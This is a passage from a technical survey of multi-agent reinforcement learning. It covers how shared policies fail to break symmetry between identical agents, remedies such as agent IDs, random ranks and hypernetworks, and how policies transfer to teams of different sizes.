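Exchanging messages helps agents that have different information, but not two agents in exactly the same situation. Both receive the same messages, compute the same vector and draw an action from the same probabilities. This symmetry saves training data, but it is a handicap when the task needs the agents to do different things.

### Two agents and two actions

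The smallest example has two agents, two actions and no state. The team earns 1 if the agents pick different actions and 0 otherwise. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) call it the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It has two optimal joint actions, (1,2) and (2,1), and swapping the agents turns one into the other.

A central controller can treat the agents symmetrically and still earn 1 every time by tossing a coin and assigning the actions (1,2) on heads and (2,1) on tails. Zinkevich and Balch's theorem guarantees a symmetric optimal joint policy of this kind.

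Two agents that choose independently from identical policies can't reliably choose different actions. If each picks action 1 with probability p, their actions differ with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most 0.5, at p = 1/2. If both always take their most probable action, they choose the same action and earn 0. The controller's policy can't be split into two independent ones, because each agent would have to choose action 1 half the time without both ever choosing it together.

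Two agents with different policies can easily solve the game if agent 1 always picks action 1 and agent 2 always picks action 2. The task is symmetric, although this pair of policies is not.

Sharing weights also prevents training from breaking the tie. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 pick action 1. The expected reward is p + q − 2pq, and its slope in p is 1 − 2q. If agent 2 slightly favours action 2, with q = 0.4, the slope is 0.2 and agent 1 moves towards action 1. That pushes agent 2 further towards action 2, so their policies diverge until the agents choose different actions. With one shared policy, the reward is 2p(1−p) and its slope is 2 − 4p, so training always moves p back to 1/2. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can learn an optimal solution with policy gradients and that a shared policy can't.

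They also prove that VDN, QMIX and all other value-based methods in which each agent maximises its own value cannot represent the payoffs of this game. With a partner that picks at random, both actions earn 0.5 on average, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one. This holds with or without shared weights.

### The same limit in message-passing networks

Morris and colleagues prove a version of this result for teams that communicate. Two agents are in the same orbit of the communication graph if some renumbering that preserves every link puts one in the place of the other. In a row of three drones, drones 1 and 3 are in the same orbit, and drone 2 is alone in its own. By their Theorem 1, a message-passing network with shared weights gives the same output to two agents that have the same observation and are in the same orbit.

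For two agents to be interchangeable, a renumbering that puts one in the other's place has to preserve the other agents' observations as well as the links. In a row of five drones, the two at the ends might have the same observation while their neighbours have different ones. The end drones then receive different messages and can act differently.

A more powerful network can remove the limit set by colour refinement, but not this one, which holds for every equivariant function. If renumbering the agents leaves the input unchanged, it must leave the output unchanged too. Morris and colleagues show that adding random numbers or unique IDs to the observations lets a network assign any chosen set of actions to the agents in an orbit, such as one agent to each action in the XOR game. With random numbers, it does so with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

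In the test task, Drone Scatter, four drones search a uniform, fenced field for a hidden target. Each drone sees only the ground directly beneath it and its own last action. The best plan is to split up, and the drones earn a reward for doing so. The table shows the average distance between pairs of drones over five runs, so higher is better. In the "sampled" columns, the drones draw their actions from the policy's probabilities, and in the "greedy" columns, they always take the highest-rated action. The noise makes up 75% of each observation.

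| Method | Sampled: plain | Sampled: IDs | Sampled: noise | Greedy: plain | Greedy: IDs | Greedy: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 11.3 | 12.1 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| IC3Net | 9.1 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| MAGIC | 7.7 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| TarMAC | 7.4 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| TarMAC + IC3Net | 8.9 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| DGN | – | – | – | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

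Drones that moved at random ended up 5.8 apart. IDs increased this distance for every method, with both sampled and greedy actions. They also shortened the search. With greedy actions, the five methods with memory needed 13 to 14 steps without IDs and 10 to 12 with them. Noise helped less, and clearly increased the distance with greedy actions only for the two methods that include IC3Net. A smaller amount of noise might work better, but the observations in this task were too short for Morris and colleagues to test that.

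With four of the five methods that allow both sampled and greedy actions, drones spread out more when actions are sampled, even without IDs or noise. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the combination of random actions, memory and each drone seeing its own last action. The drones start with the same probabilities but draw different moves, and because each remembers its own move, their later choices can differ too. If two drones each draw from four equally likely moves, they have a 1 in 64 chance of still having the same history after three steps. Greedy drones with identical inputs make identical moves, so their histories don't diverge in this way.

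Memory and sampling break ties only in tasks that last long enough. Suppose the XOR game runs for ten rounds and the agents see the reward after each one. Each agent picks at random until they earn 1, then repeats its last action. They fail in round t only if they have matched in all t rounds so far, which has probability 1/2ᵗ, so they earn about 9 out of 10 on average. In a single round, they can't average more than 0.5.

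### How large the loss can be

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which sharing a policy loses almost all the reward when there are many agents. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. If each agent independently chooses 1 with probability p, each of the two winning joint actions has probability pⁿᐟ²(1−p)ⁿᐟ², which is at most 1/2ⁿ. The best shared policy therefore has an expected reward of 2/2ⁿ, compared with an optimum of 1. With ten agents, that is about 0.002.

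But this task is not fully symmetric. The joint action (0,0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1,1) earns 1, but if agents 1 and 10 swap actions, it becomes (1,0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1,0) and earns 0. Of the 3,628,800 permutations of ten agents, only 28,800 preserve the reward. These reorder the agents within each half, and some also swap the halves. For any two agents, at least one of these permutations moves the first to the second's place, so all ten agents are of the same type in Wang and Lawry's sense, but they are not freely interchangeable.

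A fully symmetric version would give a reward of 1 for any split into two equal halves. The number of winning joint actions would rise from 2 to C(n,n/2), and the best shared policy would have an expected reward of C(n,n/2)/2ⁿ, which is 252/1,024, or 0.246, for ten agents. In the original example, the optimal reward is 512 times the best shared policy's expected reward. A factor of 126 arises because the agents must split into two particular halves, and only a factor of about 4 arises because identical agents choose independently.

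The agents in the original example lack information about the task. If each agent's observation included one bit indicating which half it belongs to, a shared policy could earn 1.

However, the loss can be large even under full symmetry. Fu and colleagues generalise the XOR game to n agents with n actions each, where the team earns 1 only if all the agents choose different actions. If the agents must use identical policies, the best they can do is choose uniformly at random, which succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ.

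| Agents | Two named halves | Any equal split | All actions different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.080 | 9 × 10⁻⁴³ |

When any equal split of the agents succeeds, the shared policy's reward falls only in proportion to 1/√n. When every agent needs a role of its own, the reward falls exponentially with n, even though the task is still symmetric. The loss from sharing a policy therefore depends on how many different roles the task needs and how exactly the team must fill them.

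### Stable against one agent, unstable against two

Sometimes a team whose agents all use the same policy can't improve by changing only one agent's policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If both taxis must use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi then changes its strategy in any way while the other keeps tossing its coin, the average is still 1.5.

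The main theorem in "For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria" covers any game in which all players receive the same payoff. If a symmetric strategy can't be improved by small changes that keep it symmetric, it is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone, even with a large change.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. If every player shifts a tiny probability ε to that action, the chance that exactly one player's action changes is proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from multiple ones. The symmetric change would then improve the payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

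A team with a shared policy therefore can't improve on a symmetric local optimum by retraining one agent separately; at least two agents have to change. If the first taxi goes to work with probability 0.5 + δ and the second with probability 0.5 − δ, the team earns 1.5 + 2δ², which is more than 1.5 for any δ other than 0. So the coin toss is a local optimum only among symmetric strategies. Even an accidental drift by one taxi is enough to destabilize it, because the other then has a single best response.

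Emmons and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Outside a class of degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all strategies if and only if it is deterministic. To see how often randomness matters, they generated games with two to five players, two to five actions and random payoffs. In 36% to 60% of these games, depending on their size, the best symmetric strategy they found was random and therefore unstable. In games whose highest payoffs always went to players who matched, the best symmetric strategy they found was never random.

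A team sometimes loses little by giving up separate roles. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more, 1 + ε, if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Identical robots that aim for the second outcome do best by choosing b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, but they succeed only 39% of the time. They do better by always choosing a, which earns only ε less than the best team of specialists.

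### When a symmetry penalty makes agents alike

A training method can also create sameness that the task does not call for. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, trained a transformer to control a whole team in Cooperative Navigation. The transformer read all the agents' observations as a sequence and added learned labels for each agent's identity and position in the list, so its decisions could depend on the order. To discourage this, they added a penalty to the training objective, weighted by a coefficient λ:

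‖ P⁻¹f(PX) − f(X) ‖²

Here X is the list of inputs, P reorders it, and f gives the scores for all the agents' actions. The penalty is zero if reordering the inputs only reorders the scores.

With three agents and λ = 0.01, the share of actions that changed when the order changed fell from 50% to 20%, but the share of time steps in which all three agents chose the same action rose from 19% to 74%. With λ = 0.05, it rose to 88%. Adding a second term that rewarded differences between the agents' policies lowered this only to 83%.

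The penalty allows agents to settle on the same action because a policy that gives every agent the same scores has a penalty of zero. The labels make the scores depend on the order of the agents, so training has to cancel their effect, which it can do by flattening the scores. Equivariance does not require agents in different places to act alike. A network that is equivariant by construction has a penalty of zero for any weights, so the penalty could not push its agents towards the same action. Removing the labels would have tested this explanation, but none of the four variants in the three-agent comparison did so.

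The evidence is also thin. The three-agent results come from three runs each, and returns varied a lot. The average return was −34.7 without the penalty, −41.8 with λ = 0.01 and −34.1 with λ = 0.05, where the standard deviation was 17. The first penalised variant also trained on reordered inputs, so its results do not isolate the penalty. The four-agent results come from a single run each:

| λ | Return | Actions that changed with the order | Steps with all agents acting alike |
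|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −58.4 | 33% | 58% |
| 0.00025 | −65.0 | 37% | 29% |
| 0.0005 | −43.1 | 12% | 81% |
| 0.001 | −66.7 | 31% | 58% |
| 0.01 | −28.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | −82.0 | 0% | 100% |

Thakur and Singhal report the best return for the run with λ = 0.0005, but in their table the best return belongs to the run with λ = 0.01, which collapsed fully. In both fully collapsed runs, all agents repeated one action at every step. One of these runs had the best return and the other the worst, so the gap between them may only reflect which action was repeated. If a team that repeats a single action can beat all the others, the other policies probably had not learned much about covering landmarks. The four-agent runs support the warning that a low order-dependence score can hide collapse, but they provide little evidence about how collapse affects performance.

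### Agent IDs and interference between agents

An agent ID is the simplest way to break a tie. Fu and colleagues tested it on Bridge, a grid version of the XOR game. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to step aside. A shared policy without IDs earned −0.64. Both a shared policy with IDs and separate policies earned −0.48, the best possible. QMIX earned −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48.

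IDs also mattered on StarCraft. Yu and colleagues reported the same win rates for their shared network on ten maps as Fu and colleagues give for a shared policy with IDs. Without IDs, the shared policy did worse on nine maps and about equally well on MMM2. On 5m vs 6m it won 35% of battles, fewer than separate networks did.

Other experiments show that a network given agent IDs may not learn to use them well. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares separate networks, a shared network and a shared network with IDs on two simple games. The Specialisation Game rewards distinct actions, and the Synchronisation Game rewards identical ones. Each episode lasts ten steps, and the agents observe the previous joint action. The table shows the average reward over ten runs.

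| Agents | Specialisation: separate | Specialisation: shared | Specialisation: shared + ID | Synchronisation: separate | Synchronisation: shared | Synchronisation: shared + ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

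In the Specialisation Game, the shared network scores 1/n at every team size, which is the share of distinct actions when all n agents act the same way. Adding agent IDs only about doubles its score in large teams, although IDs are enough in principle to reach 1.

Tessera and colleagues trace the problem to interference during training. When two agents have similar observations but need different actions, the update that helps one agent partly undoes the update that helps the other. In the shared network with IDs, the cosine similarity between the agents' gradients was negative, which indicates conflicting updates. When they removed the observations and gave the network only the ID, the gradients became nearly orthogonal and the reward rose at every team size. This helps identify the cause but is not a practical solution, because most tasks require observations.

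A larger network does not necessarily fix the problem. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) uses a task in which each agent must go to the landmark of its own colour but can't see any agent's colour. Given agent IDs, a shared network can in principle learn each agent's colour, but its performance fell sharply once there were three colours. Widening the network so that its roughly 18,000 weights grew in proportion to the number of colours did not help.

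Breaking a tie during training also fixes an arbitrary convention. Suppose two teams learn the XOR game separately, one settling on (1,2) and the other on (2,1). If agent 1 from the first team then plays with agent 2 from the second, both choose action 1 and earn 0. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies such clashes in a game with three actions. The best policies earn 2 when both agents always choose the first action or both always choose the second. Partners from different training runs may have settled on different actions, and they earn less than 1 on average. A symmetric policy that always chooses the third action earns 1 with any partner trained the same way. A strong bonus for randomness during training leads to such symmetric policies, but the paper also found cases in which the resulting policy was extremely poor.

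### Random ranks

Agents without IDs can break ties with random numbers if they share the numbers with each other. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 at every step and broadcasts it. In the attention layers, each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number bases its decision on the task alone and the one with the lowest takes all its teammates into account. All agents use the same weights, and their roles change from step to step.

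In the XOR game with two and with three players, this method succeeded every time, whether the agents sampled their actions or chose greedily. MAPPO, QMIX and several other methods with shared policies scored 0 with greedy actions. With sampled actions they scored 0.5 with two players and 0.22 with three, the highest scores possible when agents choose independently with the same probabilities.

Patil and colleagues also replaced the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and the scores fell back to 0 and 0.5. Private randomness makes each agent's choice random but gives it no information about the other agent's choice. Shared random numbers work like the central controller's coin toss, because both agents know which of them drew the higher number.

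The idea comes from distributed computing, where Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors without names can't break a tie with a deterministic rule. Patil and colleagues show that the best chance of winning the n-player game equals the chance that the agents' random strings are all different. If ten agents each broadcast 8 random bits, their strings all differ 84% of the time, and 16 bits raise this to 99.9%.

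Agents can have ranks and still fail to learn to use them. With five players and five actions, random play earns a reward in only 3.8% of attempts, and training did not converge even with extra rewards. Many tasks also don't require ranks. When four agents gathered food that reappeared at random places, a version without ranks did about as well because the agents' surroundings already differed.

### Acting in sequence

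Identical agents can act differently if they choose one after another and each sees the earlier choices. In the XOR game, the first agent picks at random and the second picks the other action. The joint policy is π(a₁) · π(a₂|a₁), which can represent the controller's coin toss exactly. With n agents, a policy of this kind can represent any joint policy.

Fu and colleagues trained a sequential policy on the four-player version of the game, where 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. It learned to use all 24, while separate policies always settled on one. On StarCraft, two marines fighting a single enemy learned to take turns attacking. The enemy turned towards whichever marine had just fired and walked back and forth until it died. Independent policies never found this tactic. But the sequential policy learned more slowly, especially in large teams.

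The Multi-Agent Transformer, which also chooses actions in sequence, matched the random ranks in Patil and colleagues' XOR tests when it trained on the same number of players as in the test. But a team of n agents needs n rounds of decisions per step, taken in an agreed order. Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents without a central controller can't agree on an order without first solving the symmetry problem. Random numbers would solve it, but the agents could then use those numbers directly, without setting an order.

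Agents can also *train* in sequence and still act at the same time, as Kuba and colleagues propose with HAPPO. Each agent has its own network, so the team can specialise, but separate networks that update simultaneously may work against each other. In the paper's example, two agents draw actions from normal distributions with means μ₁ = −0.25 and μ₂ = 0.25, and the reward is a₁a₂, so the average reward is μ₁μ₂ = −0.0625. Agent 1 gains by raising its mean and agent 2 by lowering its own. If both move by 1, the largest step the method allows here, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the average reward falls to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, agent 2 then gains by raising its mean to 1.25, and the average reward rises to 0.94. Because its agents have separate networks, HAPPO loses the pooled data that makes parameter sharing efficient.

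### Sharing only part of the network

Partial sharing tries to keep some of that efficiency while letting agents differ. Selective parameter sharing, a method by Christianos and colleagues, puts agents into groups before training and gives each group its own network. The agents first act at random to generate data. An encoder turns each agent's ID into a short vector, and a decoder uses the vector and the agent's observation and action to predict its next observation and reward. Since the decoder already has the observation and action, the vector can only add information specific to the agent. A clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar vectors. Forming the groups takes far less data than the reinforcement learning that follows.

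Christianos and colleagues tested the method on teams of up to 200 agents. They report that it can reach higher returns than both full sharing and separate networks, and that it runs considerably faster than separate networks.

*Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same grouping but keeps a single network. Its method, AdaPS, gives each group a fixed mask that switches off some of the hidden units, so the groups train different but overlapping parts of the network. With 30 agents in three groups, AdaPS needs no more weights than one shared network, while selective sharing needs three times as many and separate networks need 30 times as many. In a food-gathering task where the groups had similar jobs, AdaPS did best over four runs, and selective sharing did worse because each group's network trained on only a fraction of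 the data. In the coloured-landmark task, separate networks did best and AdaPS came close.

Neither method can solve the XOR game. Both group agents by how the environment responds to them and what rewards they receive, so two truly identical agents are put in the same group and given the same policy. In the landmark task, the agents differ by hidden colour, and the grouping recovers this difference, which is missing from the observations. These results therefore concern teams with hidden types more than teams of interchangeable agents.

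HyperMARL, the method of Tessera and colleagues, can give every agent its own policy. A shared hypernetwork takes a learned vector eᵢ for agent i and generates all the weights of that agent's policy, θᵢ = h(eᵢ). The agent's observation enters only the generated policy. The gradient for the hypernetwork's weights ψ is then

∇J(ψ) = Σᵢ (∂h(eᵢ)/∂ψ) · Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent i's generated weights. Training averages the noise in each agent's experience within Zᵢ before it combines the agents, whereas a shared network with IDs mixes identity and experience from the first layer on. If h is linear, the vectors are one-hot IDs and there is no shared bias, the method reduces to fully separate networks.

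On Dispersion, where four agents must learn complementary roles, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while shared networks struggled. On multi-agent MuJoCo, it had the highest score in three of four tasks, and in the 17-agent Humanoid task it was the only method with a shared actor that learned stably. On a version of the StarCraft benchmark, where agents do well with similar policies, it reached about the same final win rates as an ordinary shared network. When Tessera and colleagues also fed observations into the hypernetwork, results got worse on Dispersion and Humanoid, which supports their explanation that keeping observations separate from agent vectors matters.

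The learned vectors also adapted to the task. In a navigation task with four agents, they started at right angles to one another, with a cosine distance of 1. The average distance fell to 0.88 when all the agents had the same goal and stayed close to 1, at 1.01, when each had its own. The main drawback is the size of the hypernetwork, which needs many weights of its own because it outputs every weight of a policy network.

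## Transfer to teams of a different size

A one-hot agent ID ties a network to one team, because a policy with ten IDs has no input for an eleventh drone. Networks without IDs avoid this problem, and papers often call them scalable, which can mean three things. The first is that the network *runs* with a different number of agents, so its weights fit and it returns an action for each agent. The second is that a designer can *train it afresh* for larger teams without the network becoming unmanageable. The third and strongest is that weights trained at one team size *perform well* at another without further training, which the literature calls zero-shot transfer.

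A policy generalises across team sizes only if it transfers zero-shot, and most results with large teams are not evidence of this. Liu and colleagues trained a new PIC critic for each team size from 3 to 200 agents. Xu and colleagues trained separate GLPE policies for four, five and eight agents. They did not test a four-agent policy on a team of eight, although doubling the team size increased the number of weights by only 5.7%. Hao and colleagues mention transfer learning only as a potential use of HPN.

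### Why the weights fit any team

An order-free network applies the same function to each teammate's features and pools the results. A larger team adds terms to the pool but doesn't change the function, so the network can use the same weights for three teammates or thirty.

Transfer to a different team size also depends on how observations are encoded. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect objects on a grid, each in a region that a human manager assigns. Their earlier network took one position map per agent, so a fifth agent added a map that the first layer had no weights for. The new version puts all nearby agents on a single map, which discards their identities. With four agents, the two versions learned equally well.

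The table gives network sizes, in thousands of weights, from Park and colleagues' experiments on SMACv2 with the Protoss race.

| Method | 5 vs 5 | 10 vs 10 | 20 vs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTra with its own mixer | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| UPDeT-QMIX | 80.9 | 125.9 | 244.6 |
| HPN-QMIX | 144.5 | 189.8 | 309.1 |
| HPN-VDN | 106.8 | 107.1 | 107.8 |

HPN-QMIX more than doubles in size, but nearly all the growth is in QMIX's mixing network, which is used only during training. The HPN agent network grows by 64 weights per extra unit, about what one more input to a 64-unit layer would add. The growing mixer is therefore mainly an obstacle to further training at a new team size. SPECTra removes this obstacle with an attention-based mixer that works with any number of agents.

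### Sum, mean and the missing count

A network whose weights can be applied to a team of a different size will not necessarily perform well with that team. Suppose each drone's embedding is its distance to the nearest landmark, and the network combines the embeddings by taking their sum or mean. For three drones at distances 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 6 and the mean is 2. For thirty drones, ten at each distance, the sum is 60 and the mean is still 2. If the sums in training never went above 12, the next layer was not trained on inputs near 60, and its output there is unreliable. The mean stays in the range seen in training, but it is the same for three drones and thirty, so a policy that receives only the mean cannot adapt to the size of the team.

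Adding the count as an input does not guarantee transfer to a different team size. If u is the sum and c the count, the rules u/3 and u/c agree on every possible input from a team of three, so training at that size cannot favour one over the other. For thirty drones with u = 60, they return 20 and 2.

The theorem behind Deep Sets holds for a fixed number of inputs. The same trained φ and ρ also define a function for any other number, and Xu and colleagues ask how the two functions are related but leave the question open. They chose mean pooling partly because sums grow with the team. In a toy test with 5, 10 and 20 inputs, mean pooling beat sum pooling even when the target contained a sum. But they trained a new network for each size, so the test did not measure transfer. At a fixed size, a network can turn a mean into a sum by multiplying by a constant. A network trained on 5 inputs that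 learned to multiply by 5 would return a quarter of the right sum for 20 inputs.

Deep coordination graphs also average their utilities and payoffs, a choice Böhmer and colleagues made to allow for potential transfer to other graphs. On a complete graph, averaging keeps the ratio of the weight on each agent's utility to the total weight on its payoffs at 1:2 for every team size. With plain sums, the ratio would be 1:2 for three agents and 1:29 for thirty.

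Averaging can also reverse a decision that depends on one partner. In the earlier example of the two hunters, suppose each has a utility of −2 for catching, the pair has a payoff of 14 if both catch, and every other term is zero. In a team of three, catching together is worth −4/3 + 14/3 = 3.3, so they catch. In a team of thirty with 435 edges, it is worth −4/30 + 14/435 = −0.1, so they hold back, although nothing near the prey has changed. Plain sums give 10 in both cases. Averaging on a ring where the two hunters are neighbours gives 10/n for a team of n, which is always positive, because a ring has as many edges as agents.

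### Training on small teams first

Because the size of SPECTra's network does not depend on team size, Park and colleagues could train it with a curriculum, spending the first 30% of training on five-against-five battles and the remaining 70% at the target size. This gave better results than training at the target size throughout. They also moved policies from five to ten units per side, once within the same race and once from Terran to Zerg, and SPECTra did well against HPN and UPDeT. They report learning curves but no score for the five-unit policy at ten units before further training, so the results show that small battles are a good starting point for learning large ones, but not that the policies transfer zero-shot.

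Takahagi and colleagues tested both kinds of reuse. They trained four agents with separate networks, then copied one of the four to every member of a new team. The baselines were teams trained at the new size with separate networks. The researchers averaged the rewards over the choice of source agent.

| Team size | Trained at this size | Copied policy | Reward | Objects collected | Baseline's training episodes |
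|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | +12.6% | −0.2% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | −7.1% | −6.7% | 30,000 |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | −3.6% | −2.8% | 50,000 |

The row for four agents involves no change of team size, so the loss there comes from giving every agent the same policy. The gain at three agents probably comes from longer training, since the copied policy had three times as many episodes as the baseline. Takahagi and colleagues think it had learned to avoid collisions better. Performance fell only slightly when the team grew from four agents to five, but these are small changes in size, and for teams of six and eight the only evidence is maps of where the agents collected objects.

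With further training from the copied policy, a team of five overtook its baseline after 5,000 episodes, compared with the baseline's 50,000. The reported 90% saving in training episodes comes from this comparison. Counting the 30,000 episodes that produced the original policy, the saving is 30% for a single new team, and it grows if several teams start from the same policy. Reward peaked at 20,000 episodes and had fallen back by 50,000.

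### Tests on unseen sizes

A better test is to train on a range of team sizes and evaluate on sizes left out of training. In *PC3D*, Akman and Kucharski (2026) trained on teams of up to eight agents in Spread and RWARE, and up to six in a food-gathering game, then tested on teams with one or two more. Each agent's observation had a fixed width. A central critic condenses the team's observations into a few vectors and uses them to produce a summary for each agent. Each agent's network learns to predict that agent's summary from its own history, a technique called distillation. After training, the agent relies on this prediction, and a learned gate sets how strongly it affects the policy.

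The table shows returns at larger team sizes not seen in training, averaged over five runs. IPPO is PPO without a central critic. The food scores are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Spread, 9–10 agents | Food, 7–8 agents | RWARE, 9–10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | −103.4 | 8.24 | 6.17 |
| MAPPO, fixed-width critic | −86.1 | 7.91 | 2.77 |
| MAPPO, order-free critic | −84.4 | 8.40 | 5.67 |
| PC3D without distillation | −80.7 | 8.97 | 6.14 |
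| PC3D | −79.2 | 8.98 | 7.73 |

Replacing the fixed-width critic with an order-free one improved Spread by only 2%. The critic's symmetry does not by itself give the actors information about team size. PC3D did best on every task, but on Spread and the food game the version without distillation did about as well, given the variation between runs. Distillation made a larger difference in RWARE, where the standard deviation was nearly 3. Akman and Kucharski did not train any team for nine or ten agents, so the results rank the methods but do not show how much performance each one lost in transfer.

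Performance drops clearly after larger jumps in team size. Goarin, Zhou and Loianno (2026), in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning*, studied interchangeable robots that must cover a set of goals, much like the three drones. Their message-passing planner learned to imitate a central planner on teams of ten and then controlled up to fifty robots. With ten robots, an attention version and a graph-convolution version both covered about 95% of the goals in 40 seconds. With fifty, coverage fell by 23.5% with attention and by 34.5% with graph convolution. A second attention version, with a different update rule, fell by 24.5%, which suggests that attention accounts for the smaller drop.

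Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models in *s³*. All agents share one policy. Each draws a random name and sees its teammates in shuffled order, so none can learn a convention tied to a particular partner. In one task, each agent holds a private number, and some agent must submit the full sorted list. The agents trained in teams of four.

With four agents, the teams succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for a version that only imitated its own successful attempts. With eight, they succeeded more than twenty times as often as that version. The advantage lasted up to twelve agents, and with sixteen every method struggled. Each condition had a single training run.

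In the second task of Jha and colleagues, agents search a maze for an exit. Larger teams can succeed more often at this task without coordinating. If one agent finds the exit with probability 0.3, four independent agents succeed 76% of the time and eight succeed 94%. A success rate that rises with team size is therefore weak evidence that coordination transfers to larger teams. Jha and colleagues compared their teams with the same number of agents trained to search alone. With six agents, the communicating team was about seven points ahead. At the largest sizes, both kinds of team were nearly perfect.

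Teams can also shrink during a task. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) reports a demonstration in which one of two pursuing drones was switched off partway through a flight, and the other kept chasing the target without retraining. The stationary drone still got in the target's way, and the paper gives no success rate for the demonstration, so the result shows little more than that the policy keeps running.

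### What changes with the size of the team

Adding robots to a fixed space raises their density. In a field 20 metres square, ten robots have 40 square metres each, and fifty have 8. Robots trained in the smaller team will therefore usually have closer neighbours in the larger one. Akman and Kucharski note that in RWARE, extra robots can deliver more shelves but also block the aisles, so the best behaviour may change from taking the shortest route to giving way. An order-free network can apply what it has learned about close neighbours to whichever robot is close, but it has no experience of traffic jams if none occurred in training.

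If the field grows in proportion to the team, most agents' surroundings look much as before, so a policy that depends only on those surroundings has a good chance of transferring. This is the most favourable case for a symmetric network, and transfer here relies on locality as much as on symmetry.

Suppose a team must divide its labour so that exactly one drone stays behind as a radio relay, and identical drones volunteer independently. With three drones, the best probability of volunteering is 1/3, which produces exactly one relay 44% of the time. If thirty drones keep that probability, they produce exactly one relay only about 8 times in 100,000, whereas a probability of 1/30 would succeed 37% of the time. The policy therefore has to depend on the team size n, but a network that pools by averaging does not receive n. Even with n as an input, training at one size can't teach the rule 1/n.

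The sorting task has the same structure. Depending on which teammates have reported, an agent's inbox can be in 8 states with four agents and 32,768 with sixteen. Waiting for three messages works only with four agents, but waiting for a message from every teammate works at any team size. Jha and colleagues point out that agents must learn a rule that works at any size. Training on several sizes lets the learning algorithm distinguish between the two kinds of rule, which is the main argument for PC3D's mixed training.

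Copying one policy to every agent can also remove roles. In Takahagi and colleagues' teams, agents with separate networks tended to settle in different parts of a shared region, while copies of one policy spread evenly over all of it. An order-free network can still give agents different jobs when their observations or instructions differ. Agent IDs would restore fixed roles but tie the policy to the original team, whereas random ranks can be assigned in a team of any size.

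Goarin and colleagues' robots each receive messages from two neighbours in each of two rounds, so a robot has access to the observations of at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 robots, including itself. That is most of a team of ten but only 14% of a team of fifty, and the best assignment of robots to goals can depend on the whole team. Each robot pooled two messages at both team sizes, so the drop in coverage can't come from summing more messages.

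More communication rounds would give each agent information from farther away, but they take time. In simulated flights with ten robots that replanned every half second, a total delay of 0.2 seconds lengthened the task by about 4% to 6%, and a delay of 0.6 seconds lengthened it by 32% to 39%. At 0.1 seconds per round, five rounds would use up the whole planning interval.

Reliability matters as well as distance. If each transfer of a number between agents succeeds with probability 0.9, a given agent collects every other agent's number 73% of the time in a team of four and 21% in a team of sixteen. To keep the success rate at 73% in the larger team, the failure rate per transfer has to fall from 10% to about 2%. Jha and colleagues use this argument to derive an upper limit on team success of N·q^(N−1), for N agents and transfer probability q. With sixteen agents, the limit is below 1 only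 if q is under about 0.83, so the limit explains the direction of the decline better than its size. When agents share weights, every exchange in training improves the same skill, but the number of exchanges that must succeed stays the same.

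## Rotations, reflections and other symmetries beyond permutation

An order-free policy for the three drones still has to learn separately how to reach a landmark in the east and one in the north. If the field has no preferred direction, these are the same problem rotated, and a network can have this symmetry built in too. Reordering the agents changes only which agent holds each observation, while rotating the scene also changes what each observation contains and which action is right.

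### Turning a city with four traffic lights

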